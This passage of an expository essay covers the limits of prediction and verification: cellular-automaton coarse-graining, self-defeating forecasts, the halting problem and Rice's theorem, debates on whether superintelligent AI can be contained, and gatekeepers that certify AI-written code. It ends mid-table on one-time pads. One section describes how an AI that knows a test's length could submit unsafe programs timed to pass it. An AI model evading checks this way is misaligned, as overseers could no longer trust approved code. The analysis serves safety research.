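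### Coarse-graining cellular automata

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) used a three-step method to investigate whether an irreducible automaton might still be predictable in outline.

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a translation *P* that turns each possible block into a single coarse cell, discarding some of the information.
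3. Look for another automaton *B*, acting on the coarse cells, that keeps pace with the original automaton *A*. Running *A* for *N* steps and then translating must give the same row as translating first and then running *B* for one step.

In symbols, *P*(*A*ᴺ(*s*)) = *B*(*P*(*s*)) for every starting row *s*. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly, so a successful coarse-graining is guaranteed to be correct for every run. The condition is easy to check because the next value of a coarse cell depends on only three blocks, so with *N* = 3 there are 2⁹ = 512 cases.

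For example, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells of rule 146, which looks random, into blocks of three and translated 111 to 1 and every other block to 0. The resulting coarse automaton is rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so every run of 1s shrinks from both ends.

The table shows why this works. Under rule 146 a cell becomes 1 only from 111, 100 or 001. Trying these for three adjacent cells shows that three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row. Those five must have come from seven, and so on. If the longest run of 1s in the starting row is 11 cells, three adjacent 1s cannot appear at the fifth step or later, because they would require a starting run of at least 13. The rest of the pattern may still be just as hard to predict.

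Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the mirror images and 0–1 reversals of these. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they said they suspected that limited computing power was the obstacle, but didn't know.

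Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to translate blocks of seven cells into 0s and 1s, too many to try one by one, so they wrote a program that abandons a partial translation as soon as it leads to a contradiction. It completed the search on an ordinary laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 difficult rules. Nobody had a method of proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so it remained unknown whether those 16 have one.

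The result for rule 110 is the most striking but also the least informative. This automaton can run any program, but the pattern 01010 never appears after the first row. The proof again needs only the rule table.

1. Suppose that a cell becomes 0 from 100 or 000, and that the next cell to its right becomes 1. The neighbourhood of that next cell begins with 00, so it must be 001.
2. The neighbourhood of the cell after that begins with 01, and rule 110 turns both 010 and 011 into 1. So a 0 that came from 100 or 000 can't be the start of 010.
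3. The first 0 of 01010 must therefore have come from 111. The 1 after it then came from 110, and the middle 0 came from 100.
4. The middle 0 is also the start of 010, which step 2 rules out.

Translating 01010 to 1 and every other block of five to 0 turns rule 110 into rule 0, which sets every cell to 0 after one step and leaves it there. This means no block is 01010 after the first coarse step, which is a safety property of a system whose long-run behaviour no algorithm can fully predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the coarse dynamics predictable, "however trivial". *Prediction* makes a stronger claim, that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" under coarse-graining.

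Weeks, Polack and Stepney of the University of York make the same criticism more generally in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*. They observe that many rules coarse-grain to rule 0 or rule 255, which is valid but shows nothing about the underlying behaviour. They also tried coarse-grainings that can sometimes be wrong. With blocks of two cells, the exact method reduces rule 186 to rule 128, which captures only triangular patterns that soon die out. Their looser method reduces it to rule 170, which makes occasional mistakes but captures the diagonal stripes that persist.

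A coarse description may also be no easier to predict than the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld found another coarse-graining of rule 110 that merges only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks. The resulting 63-symbol automaton reproduces all the long-run behaviour of rule 110, so it is just as complex.

Israeli and Goldenfeld did find a more useful case in a 14-state universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. In the coarse version, each cell keeps its value forever, and these values track three kinds of lasting structure in the original. But this result depended on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in parts of the rule table that the design leaves open. They also argued from experiments with randomly generated rules that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, though they had no formal proof. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out useful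 coarse predictions, but the particular prediction someone wants may not be available.

### Forecasts that reach their subject

The third obstacle arises even with perfect measurements and a fast computer. A lamp can be wired to take a forecast of its own state as input and do the opposite. If the forecast is "on", the lamp stays off, and if it is "off", the lamp lights. No forecast given to the lamp can therefore be correct, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the lamp works.

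A forecast can be correct even when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if there were no polls, and loses a quarter of a point for every point above 50 that a published poll gives him. A pollster who publishes 58 will be right, because the poll lowers the candidate's share from 60 to 58. Suppose instead that 15 per cent of the electorate are supporters who desert him whenever a poll shows him winning. Then any figure above 50 leaves him with 45, any other figure leaves him with 60, and no published figure can be correct. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) used this kind of jump in voters' response to show the limits of a result by Herbert Simon, who had shown that accurate public forecasts of group behaviour are sometimes possible.

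Scriven's main argument applied even to forecasts that nobody announces. Suppose an agent must choose among several options and cares most about proving a predictor wrong. The agent has all the predictor's information and can work out what follows from it before he has to choose. If that information implied that he would take a certain option, he would discover this and take another. So the information is either partly false or implies no definite forecast. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor, since the agent can reconstruct it. Scriven added that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive.

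David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), pointed out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor has time to finish calculating what the agent will do, and that the agent has time to repeat that calculation. Each may be able to do enough calculation against some opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can do enough against each other.

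Suppose the agent can carry out at most a million steps of calculation before he must choose. A predictor that can carry out many more steps can work through the agent's whole calculation, including what he does if he runs out of time. The agent can't repeat this longer calculation, so he never learns the forecast and it comes true. If the predictor is instead the one limited to a million steps, an agent who can carry out many more can repeat its calculation and then do something other than what it predicted.

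Lewis and Richardson argue that if Scriven gives the agent unlimited time, the predictor could have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and both would have had enough time. So unless Scriven's assumption is true, both would have to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle.

Lewis and Richardson still accept a weaker claim than Scriven's, that for every predictor there is some agent it can't predict. Scriven wanted a single agent that no predictor could predict. Later mathematical results support the weaker claim. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that for any device that makes inferences there is something it can't infer, but allows that a second device might infer it. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum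 control* (2026) shows how to construct, for any deterministic predictor with a known limit on its running time, an experiment that it predicts wrongly. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself and then reverses the first digit of the answer. It needs enough time to run the predictor to the end, which is the advantage that Lewis and Richardson said the agent must have.

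Philosophers have since returned to the question as "the paradox of predictability", mostly to ask what it implies about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish an observer outside the universe from a predictor inside it. Determinism implies that the outside observer could in principle predict everything, but not that the inside predictor could. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if an all-knowing intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device like the lamp. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The lamp will do the opposite of any forecast it receives regardless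 of who is right about determinism.

One solution is to keep the forecast from the agent. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests sealing it in an envelope or using a *cryptographic commitment*, a locked message that the predictor can't alter afterwards and the agent can't read until the predictor releases the key. This works against the lamp, which can't calculate anything. It may fail if the agent has enough information and computing time to reconstruct the forecast, or if the predictor acts on the forecast. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The refusal reveals that the insurer expects another accident, and the driver may take more care and avoid it.

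The other way out is to forecast something the agent can't prevent. Making the forecast vaguer is not enough by itself. Scriven notes that an agent can defy a prediction of how often he will choose from a group of options as easily as a prediction of a single choice. But Scriven also accepts that anyone can safely predict that the agent will take one of the options open to him. Such a forecast can be public, and it needs no advantage in computing time. The forecast that the counter will never show 7 is an example.

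## Why no method can judge every program

The forecast that the counter will never show 7 depends on a proof that somebody had to find for that particular counter. No general method can replace such proofs, because whether a program satisfies a constraint is undecidable. Mathematicians showed in the 1930s that this holds even for the question of whether a program ever stops. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, so it doesn't support some writers' conclusion that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI.

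### The halting problem

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops when run on it. The *halting problem* is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no algorithm can do this. The usual proof uses a program that, like the lamp described earlier, takes a forecast of its own behavior and does the opposite.

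1. Suppose that a program *D* solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program and any input, *D* always finishes and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program *G*. It takes the text of a program and asks *D* whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. If *D* answers "halts", *G* goes into an endless loop. If *D* answers "runs forever", *G* stops.
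3. Now give *G* its own text. If *D* answers that *G* halts, *G* loops forever. If *D* answers that *G* runs forever, *G* stops. *D* is wrong either way.
4. So no program can do what *D* was supposed to do.

*D* always finishes and nothing limits how long *G* may run, so *G* always has the time that Lewis and Richardson said such an agent needs.

If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate that it halts, which anyone can check by running it for that many steps. Suppose every program that runs forever had a checkable certificate too. Then we could solve the halting problem by alternating between running a program for one more step and testing the next possible certificate, until either the program stopped or we found a valid certificate. Since no program can solve the halting problem, every sound system of certificates must miss some programs that run forever. It can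 still cover others. For example, a program that starts at 10 and keeps adding 2 until it reaches 7 will run forever, and a proof that its total is always even is a certificate of that.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost every question about a program's outputs. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, it gives for each input. A property is *trivial* if every program has it or none does. Rice proved that every non-trivial property of this kind is undecidable.

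Take the property "gives an odd output for at least one input".

1. A program that loops forever on every input gives no output at all, so it lacks the property.
2. Choose a program *Q* that has the property, such as one that prints 7 whatever its input.
3. Given any program *p* and any input *w*, write a program *M* that first runs *p* on *w*, ignores the result, and then does whatever *Q* would do.
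4. If *p* halts on *w*, then *M* prints 7 and has the property. If *p* runs forever, *M* never gets as far as *Q* and lacks the property.
5. A method that could always tell whether *M* has the property could therefore tell whether *p* halts on *w*, for every *p* and *w*. No such method exists.

The same proof works for any other non-trivial property, with a suitable choice of *Q*. (If the looping program has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.) So although evenness was easy to prove for the counter, no algorithm can decide for every program whether all its outputs are even.

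### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They consider a machine that runs a program, *R*, on the state of the world, *D*, and acts on the world according to the output. They say that containing the machine requires a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that determines whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans, and a control that lets the program run if and only if it won't.

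The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs some program *T* on an input *I* and then carries out an operation that harms humans. *T* has no contact with the outside world while it runs, so it can't do any harm itself. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A harm test that worked for every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

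Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that containing it is impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, they write more cautiously of "total containment". Germany's Max Planck Society brought the result to a wider public with *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a title that goes well beyond the theorem.

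The theorem about the harm test is correct, but it doesn't rule out most of what people ordinarily mean by containment. Alfonseca and colleagues define a control strategy as one that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A strategy that never lets the machine act would prevent all harm, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore shows that no control can be both sound (preventing all harm) and complete (allowing all harmless actions) for every program, but it doesn't show that soundness alone is impossible.

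### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge raised another objection, that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system correctly implements its specification. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. Yampolskiy also writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs", though he doubts that people could keep a powerful AI confined.

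Alfonseca and colleagues use an example to show how hard such questions are, but it also supports CSER. A Turing machine is a very simple abstract computer, and one with five states has a tiny program. In 2016, mathematicians believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but still couldn't prove it. No single method can settle this question for machines of every size, but in 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

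Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They therefore assume that it can run any program. In an article for the technology site Motherboard, Pearson (2016) discussed making an AI behave properly from the start and quoted Alfonseca's belief that it would "not be feasible to make sure that it won't ever cause harm".

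CSER replies that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do and have reasons for doing them.

Some questions about a system can be answered even if the system can run every program. Rule 110, for example, is a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, yet it never produces the pattern 01010 after its first row. The claim that useful AI can't also be provably safe is therefore a conjecture about engineering, and the halting problem doesn't settle it. CSER's reply shows that the theorem doesn't prevent a proof for a particular AI, but not that anyone will find one, and CSER warns that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice.

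### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Matthew Fox (2024) questions how far Rice's theorem applies by distinguishing properties of functions from *traits* of machines. A trait can be any set of machines, such as those with exactly 12 states. Some machines have this trait and others don't, but we can easily decide which by counting their states. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the trait isn't *semantic*. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, so does every machine that computes the same function. Running time and memory use aren't semantic, because two machines can give identical outputs while one is slower or uses more memory.

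Fox concludes that it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. This is a fair criticism of one claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, who use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. A program that answers hard questions in a second can compute the same function as one that takes a billion years, but few people would call the two equally intelligent. If intelligence depends partly on speed, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to intelligence.

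But a trait that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. "Runs for more than 100 steps on input 0" isn't semantic, and it can be decided by running the machine for 101 steps. "Carries out a certain instruction at some point" isn't semantic either, because a program might carry out the instruction without any effect on its output. Yet it is undecidable, because a program can run any other program first and carry out the instruction only if that program halts. HaltHarm's proof also relies directly on the halting problem, so Fox's distinction doesn't undermine it.

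### Systems designed to stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues at the Aeronautics Institute of Technology in Brazil accept that no method can check every AI, and propose building only AIs that people can check. Developers would start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and the method can produce infinitely many of them. The evenness proof has the same structure, with 10 as the starting component and the two moves as the operations.

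Melo and colleagues also want every system to be certain to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. If its input is always *L* bits long, a checker could try all 2^*L* inputs and test each output with a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. They point out that this is usually far too slow, and that it takes less computation to use a run-time monitor, which runs the judge while the system is operating and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one.

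Putting the network in a loop can remove the guarantee. A language model that keeps generating text until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own cap. The judge also assesses only one output at a time, so a series of acceptable outputs might still be unacceptable as a whole.

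The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), needs a qualification. Halting makes a constraint decidable if there are finitely many possible inputs, but not always if there are infinitely many. For any program *p* and input *w*, we can write a new program that, on input *n*, runs *p* on *w* for *n* steps and outputs 1 if *p* has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The new program always halts, but it outputs 0 for every *n* if and only if *p* runs forever on *w*.

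When there are finitely many inputs, the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to check them all. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting a system to a number of states that people could check in practice, such as 2^80. A million computers, each checking a billion states per second, would need about 38 years to check that many. The researchers also acknowledge that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned, and that somebody still has to write the judge.

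### Gumbau Mezquita's rejoinder

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from Jaume I University in Spain, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the problem remains even when systems are finite. He agrees that an exhaustive search can check any one finite system. But a general AI needs a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might run in, and he argues that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out such a guarantee.

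Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no sound system of certificates can prove every statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, that is true in every finite structure. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete run from start to halt, recorded in a finite table. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when the program halts. So proving that no finite structure satisfies it means proving that the program runs forever, and no sound system of certificates can do that for every program that runs forever.

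The theorem supports Gumbau Mezquita's claim that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds in all finite configurations. But it doesn't rule out a proof for one specification and one design. For example, the proof that the counter stays even covers runs of every finite length without anyone checking them one at a time.

Some of his other claims are stronger than his theorems. He infers from Rice's theorem that every non-trivial alignment property of "a Turing-complete AGI" (one that can carry out any computation) is undecidable. But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and people may still be able to prove something about a particular one. Suppose a program that can carry out any computation is changed to double each number before printing it. It can still carry out any computation, since a user can halve the result, but it provably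 never prints an odd number. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also concludes from the halting problem that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The doubling program may well be unpredictable in detail, but we can still predict that every number it prints will be even.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that, for some specifications, checking even a fixed finite system must take exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE. Under this widely believed conjecture, some problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory have no polynomial-time solution, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*. But the conjecture doesn't exclude running times between polynomial and exponential, such as *n*^(log *n*). Such statements also describe how running time grows as problems get larger, so they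 don't determine how long it takes to check one particular system. His results about fixed systems do establish that no checker can be sound, complete and fast on every case. His results about systems that modify themselves need a separate assessment.

### What finite evidence can settle

Tomás Pérez-Acle, of San Sebastián University in Chile, asks which kinds of rule a checker could confirm that a program obeys. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a single-author preprint, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code, whether each one may run. He builds on classical results, and most of his proofs are short enough to check by hand. He considers three rules, each on its own:

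- *Safety.* The program must never carry out a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe.
- *Confidentiality.* The program receives a secret that is either 0 or 1, and must publish the same report in both cases.
- *Response.* The program must eventually answer every request.

Every verdict must come with a certificate. Pérez-Acle calls a class of programs *confirmable* if some sound system of certificates covers all its members. The class of programs that break the safety rule is confirmable, because the number of steps after which the safe opens serves as a certificate, but the class of programs that obey the rule is not. For the confidentiality and response rules, neither class is confirmable.

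His proof builds five programs around a "puzzle", which can be any program and input for which someone wants to know whether it halts.

| Program | If the puzzle runs forever | If the puzzle halts |
|---|---|---|
| Run the puzzle, then open the safe | Obeys safety | Breaks safety |
| Run the puzzle, then publish the secret | Obeys confidentiality, because both reports are empty | Breaks confidentiality |
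| If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run the puzzle, then publish 0 | Breaks confidentiality, because one report is empty | Obeys confidentiality |
| On request *n*, run the puzzle for *n* steps. If it has halted, loop forever; otherwise answer | Obeys response | Breaks response, because it ignores all later requests |
| On any request, run the puzzle, then answer | Breaks response | Obeys response |

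In each row, a certificate for the verdict in the middle column would prove that the puzzle runs forever. No sound system has a certificate for every puzzle that runs forever, so no sound system can certify every program with that verdict. A hypothetical device that could answer every halting question would settle the safety rule for all programs, but not the other two.

Pérez-Acle's theorem is that some safe programs will always lack a certificate. He writes in his abstract that under a prohibition "no safe program can be cleared for good", which is too strong if taken literally. A gatekeeper can read a program, see that it contains no instruction to open the safe, and clear it. Pérez-Acle's own sound methods certified the safety of 98.2 per cent of the 483,641 programs with one to four instructions.

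He also shows that a checker can confirm that a program obeys a rule about visible behaviour exactly when an algorithm can list a set of finite records of behaviour such that a program obeys the rule if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. A checker can confirm "On the first request, ask for approval before doing anything else", because once the program has asked, nothing it does later can break the rule. It can't confirm "Ask for approval before every payment", because the program might make its next payment without asking. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require visible actions, where they can, rather than forbid actions.

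In his simplest example of a safe-looking program that nobody can certify, the program tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length. CSER is right that engineers deal with particular programs, but nobody knows whether this particular short program is safe.

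Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct, for any sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook leaves out. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies the program, which searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see that this program is safe and add it to the list, but the same construction then yields another safe program that the longer rulebook omits.

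Making the checker random doesn't help. Suppose a checker tosses coins and gives the correct verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every program. An ordinary algorithm could simulate it on all toss sequences of increasing length, add up the probability of each verdict, and output the first verdict whose total passes 1/2. That verdict would always be correct, so the algorithm would decide an undecidable question.

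### Time limits and the program that asks its checker

A time limit makes all three rules decidable if there are finitely many requests. To find out whether a program opens the safe within *T* steps, a checker can run it for *T* steps. One might hope that a clever checker could find the answer much faster by reading the code. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program, using a program that asks the checker about itself:

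1. The program contains the checker's code and the number *T*, and can reproduce its own text, which is possible by a standard programming technique.
2. It runs the checker on its own text and asks whether it will open the safe within *T* steps.
3. If the verdict is "permitted", it opens the safe. If the verdict is "forbidden", it stops without opening it.

If the checker gives its verdict early enough for the program to act on it within the limit, the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore keep working until the program has too little time left to open the safe, when it can correctly answer "permitted". This takes at least a constant fraction of *T* steps, since running the checker inside another program may slow it down. Lewis and Richardson described this contest over computing time between an agent, here the program, and a predictor, here the checker.

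The program can be short even when the limit is very large. A limit of a trillion steps takes only 40 binary digits to write, and the rest of the code stays the same length. So no checker that is always right can have a running time that grows only modestly with the length of the programs it checks.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable but can still leave it impractical to answer. A program with *m* bits of memory, including its position in the code, has only 2^*m* possible configurations. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2^*m* steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never open it. But any checker that is always correct needs a number of steps proportional to 2^*m* on some program of about *m* bits. At a billion steps per second, 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years.

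Pérez-Acle tried the construction on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time, while the other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation. A checker can still be fast and sound if it sometimes fails to approve a safe program.

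### Random programs and hostile programs

Most programs aren't written to defeat their checker. To see how often simple tests fail on ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and counted how many unsafe ones had not yet opened the safe. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs across all lengths, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

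These figures leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle couldn't establish. They may therefore overstate the tests' accuracy, because a program that opens the safe only after a very long run is hard to classify. Running the confidentiality tests for longer didn't remove every error. Some programs publish the same endless report whatever the secret is, but at a speed that depends on the secret. When a test stops at any fixed moment, the report may be further along for one secret than for another, and the test then wrongly forbids the program.

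The results don't cover programs written to deceive the checker. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number *d* and opens the safe at step 2*d* + 3. With *d* = 63, it opens the safe at step 129, one step after a 128-step test ends. Random instructions rarely produce such a delay, but a programmer who knows the length of the test can produce it with a few lines of code. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps, while a similar program that opens the safe when it finds a square of at least one million failed at step 1,001.

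An AI that writes code doesn't choose its instructions at random, so the error rates for random programs don't apply to it. Its programs might violate the rule more or less often than random ones if it isn't trying to evade the test. An AI that is trying to evade the test, and knows how long the test lasts, could submit unsafe programs that all pass.

### Approving a checkable subset

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle separates the programs it *must* allow from those it merely *may* allow. Let *P* be the set of all programs that obey the rule, and let *O* be the part of *P* that the gatekeeper is obliged to let through. It needs a set *A* of approved programs that contains all of *O* and nothing outside *P*:

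*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some decidable set *A* satisfies it. If *O* includes every safe program, *A* would have to equal *P*, which is undecidable. But *O* can be much smaller, such as when users need only programs that load a number and return it. These programs all obey the three rules, and the gatekeeper can approve exactly those by inspecting their text. Whether a useful *A* exists therefore depends on what users need the programs to do.

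Some checkers in everyday use work this way. The Linux operating system lets users add small extension programs to its core, but only if a component called the eBPF verifier can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program must also supply a proof that it is safe.

The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. For the safety rule, any sound list omits infinitely many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often a very crude check approves safe systems, using small finite systems for which the exact answers are available. The check approves a system only if the system contains no instruction to open the safe. It approved 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

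A programmer can sometimes make a rejected program pass with a small change, such as replacing the Goldbach program's instruction to open the safe with an instruction to stop. The new version can never open the safe, and it passes even the crude check. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the new version does exactly what the original would have done. This works because opening the safe is a single instruction that a checker can find in the code, whereas no single instruction corresponds to harming people.

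## Guarantees that hold against any opponent

A gatekeeper that approves only programs with a checkable proof of safety doesn't need to know who wrote them. Similar guarantees exist for games, secret messages and answers from untrusted computers. In each case the proof covers everything the opponent could do, so nobody has to predict what the opponent will do or assume that the opponent is unskilled.

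### Nim

In Nim, two players start with several heaps of counters and take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901.

The strategy uses the *binary sum* of the heaps. To find it, write each heap's size in binary, then put a 1 under every column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the others. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum is 010:

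| Heap | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move should make the sum zero. Only the 2s column is odd, so she has to change that digit in one heap and leave every other digit alone. Reducing the 3 to 1 does this, and no other move works because the same change would turn the 4 into 6 or the 5 into 7, and players can't add counters.

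If she restores the sum to zero after each of her opponent's moves, she wins against anyone.

1. If the sum is zero, any move makes it non-zero. The move changes at least one binary digit of one heap, so that digit's column goes from even to odd.
2. If the sum is not zero, some move makes it zero. Find the leftmost odd column and choose a heap with a 1 in it. Flip that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller, and she can reach the new size by removing counters.
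3. When no counters are left, the sum is zero. By step 1, the opponent always leaves a non-zero sum, so he can never take the last counter.
4. Every move removes at least one counter, so the game ends, and she takes the last one.

Suppose the heaps are 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 3. The sum of 1, 4 and 3 is 110, so she flips the first two digits of the 4, which makes it 2. The heaps are now 1, 2 and 3, and their sum is zero again.

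"The sum is zero after each of her moves" is an invariant, but unlike the counter's evenness, it holds only if she responds correctly to every move. A single mistake gives her opponent the winning strategy.

### Checkers and chess

Nobody has found a rule for checkers as simple as the binary sum, so Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) relied on computation. In *Checkers Is Solved*, they announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The proof includes a strategy that keeps their program from losing to any opponent, whichever colour it plays.

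Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the researchers analyzed the game from both its start and its end. Working backwards, they began with positions that have only one piece, where the side with the piece has won. They then worked out the result of every position with two pieces, then three, and so on up to ten, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so games soon get down to ten pieces.

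The researchers searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions with known results. A strategy needs only one good move at each of its own turns, but it must include a reply to every move the opponent could make. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. To show that Black can at least draw, the researchers needed only one of these, from square 9 to square 13, and they proved that it secures at least a draw against each of White's seven replies. To show that White can at least draw, they needed one good reply to each of Black's seven openings. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game.

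Marion Tinsley, whom the researchers consider the greatest player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. That record gave strong reason to expect that he wouldn't lose his next game, but the program's strategy has been proven never to lose. The proof doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders.

Nobody can check this proof by hand, unlike the proof for Nim. The computation started in 1989 and used dozens of computers, any of which could have made an error. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results as they went, and others independently confirmed some parts. They also argued that a mistake 40 moves deep would almost certainly not change the result for the opening position. This is good evidence that the proof is correct, but the argument about deep mistakes is only probabilistic.

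Chess is finite too, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw, but nobody has proved which. Researchers have complete tables for positions with up to seven pieces, but the game starts with 32. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions at between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, and checkers has roughly the square root of that. A machine examining a billion positions per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to examine 10⁴⁰ chess positions. A proof could skip most positions, as it did in checkers, but nobody knows how to skip enough. Without such a proof, Deep Blue's strength was only a reason to expect it to win.

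A proof that a winning strategy exists may not show what the strategy is. In the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy herself, so both players would win, which is impossible. The first player therefore has a winning strategy, but nobody knows what it is for large boards.

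### Secret messages

A *one-time pad* is a list of random letters, at least as long as the message, which the sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the pad to the corresponding letter of the message, and starts again from A after passing Z. The receiver subtracts the pad to recover the message.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QASMDH and knows that it is an order either to attack or to defend. Both orders fit:

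| Message | Pad | Encrypted message |
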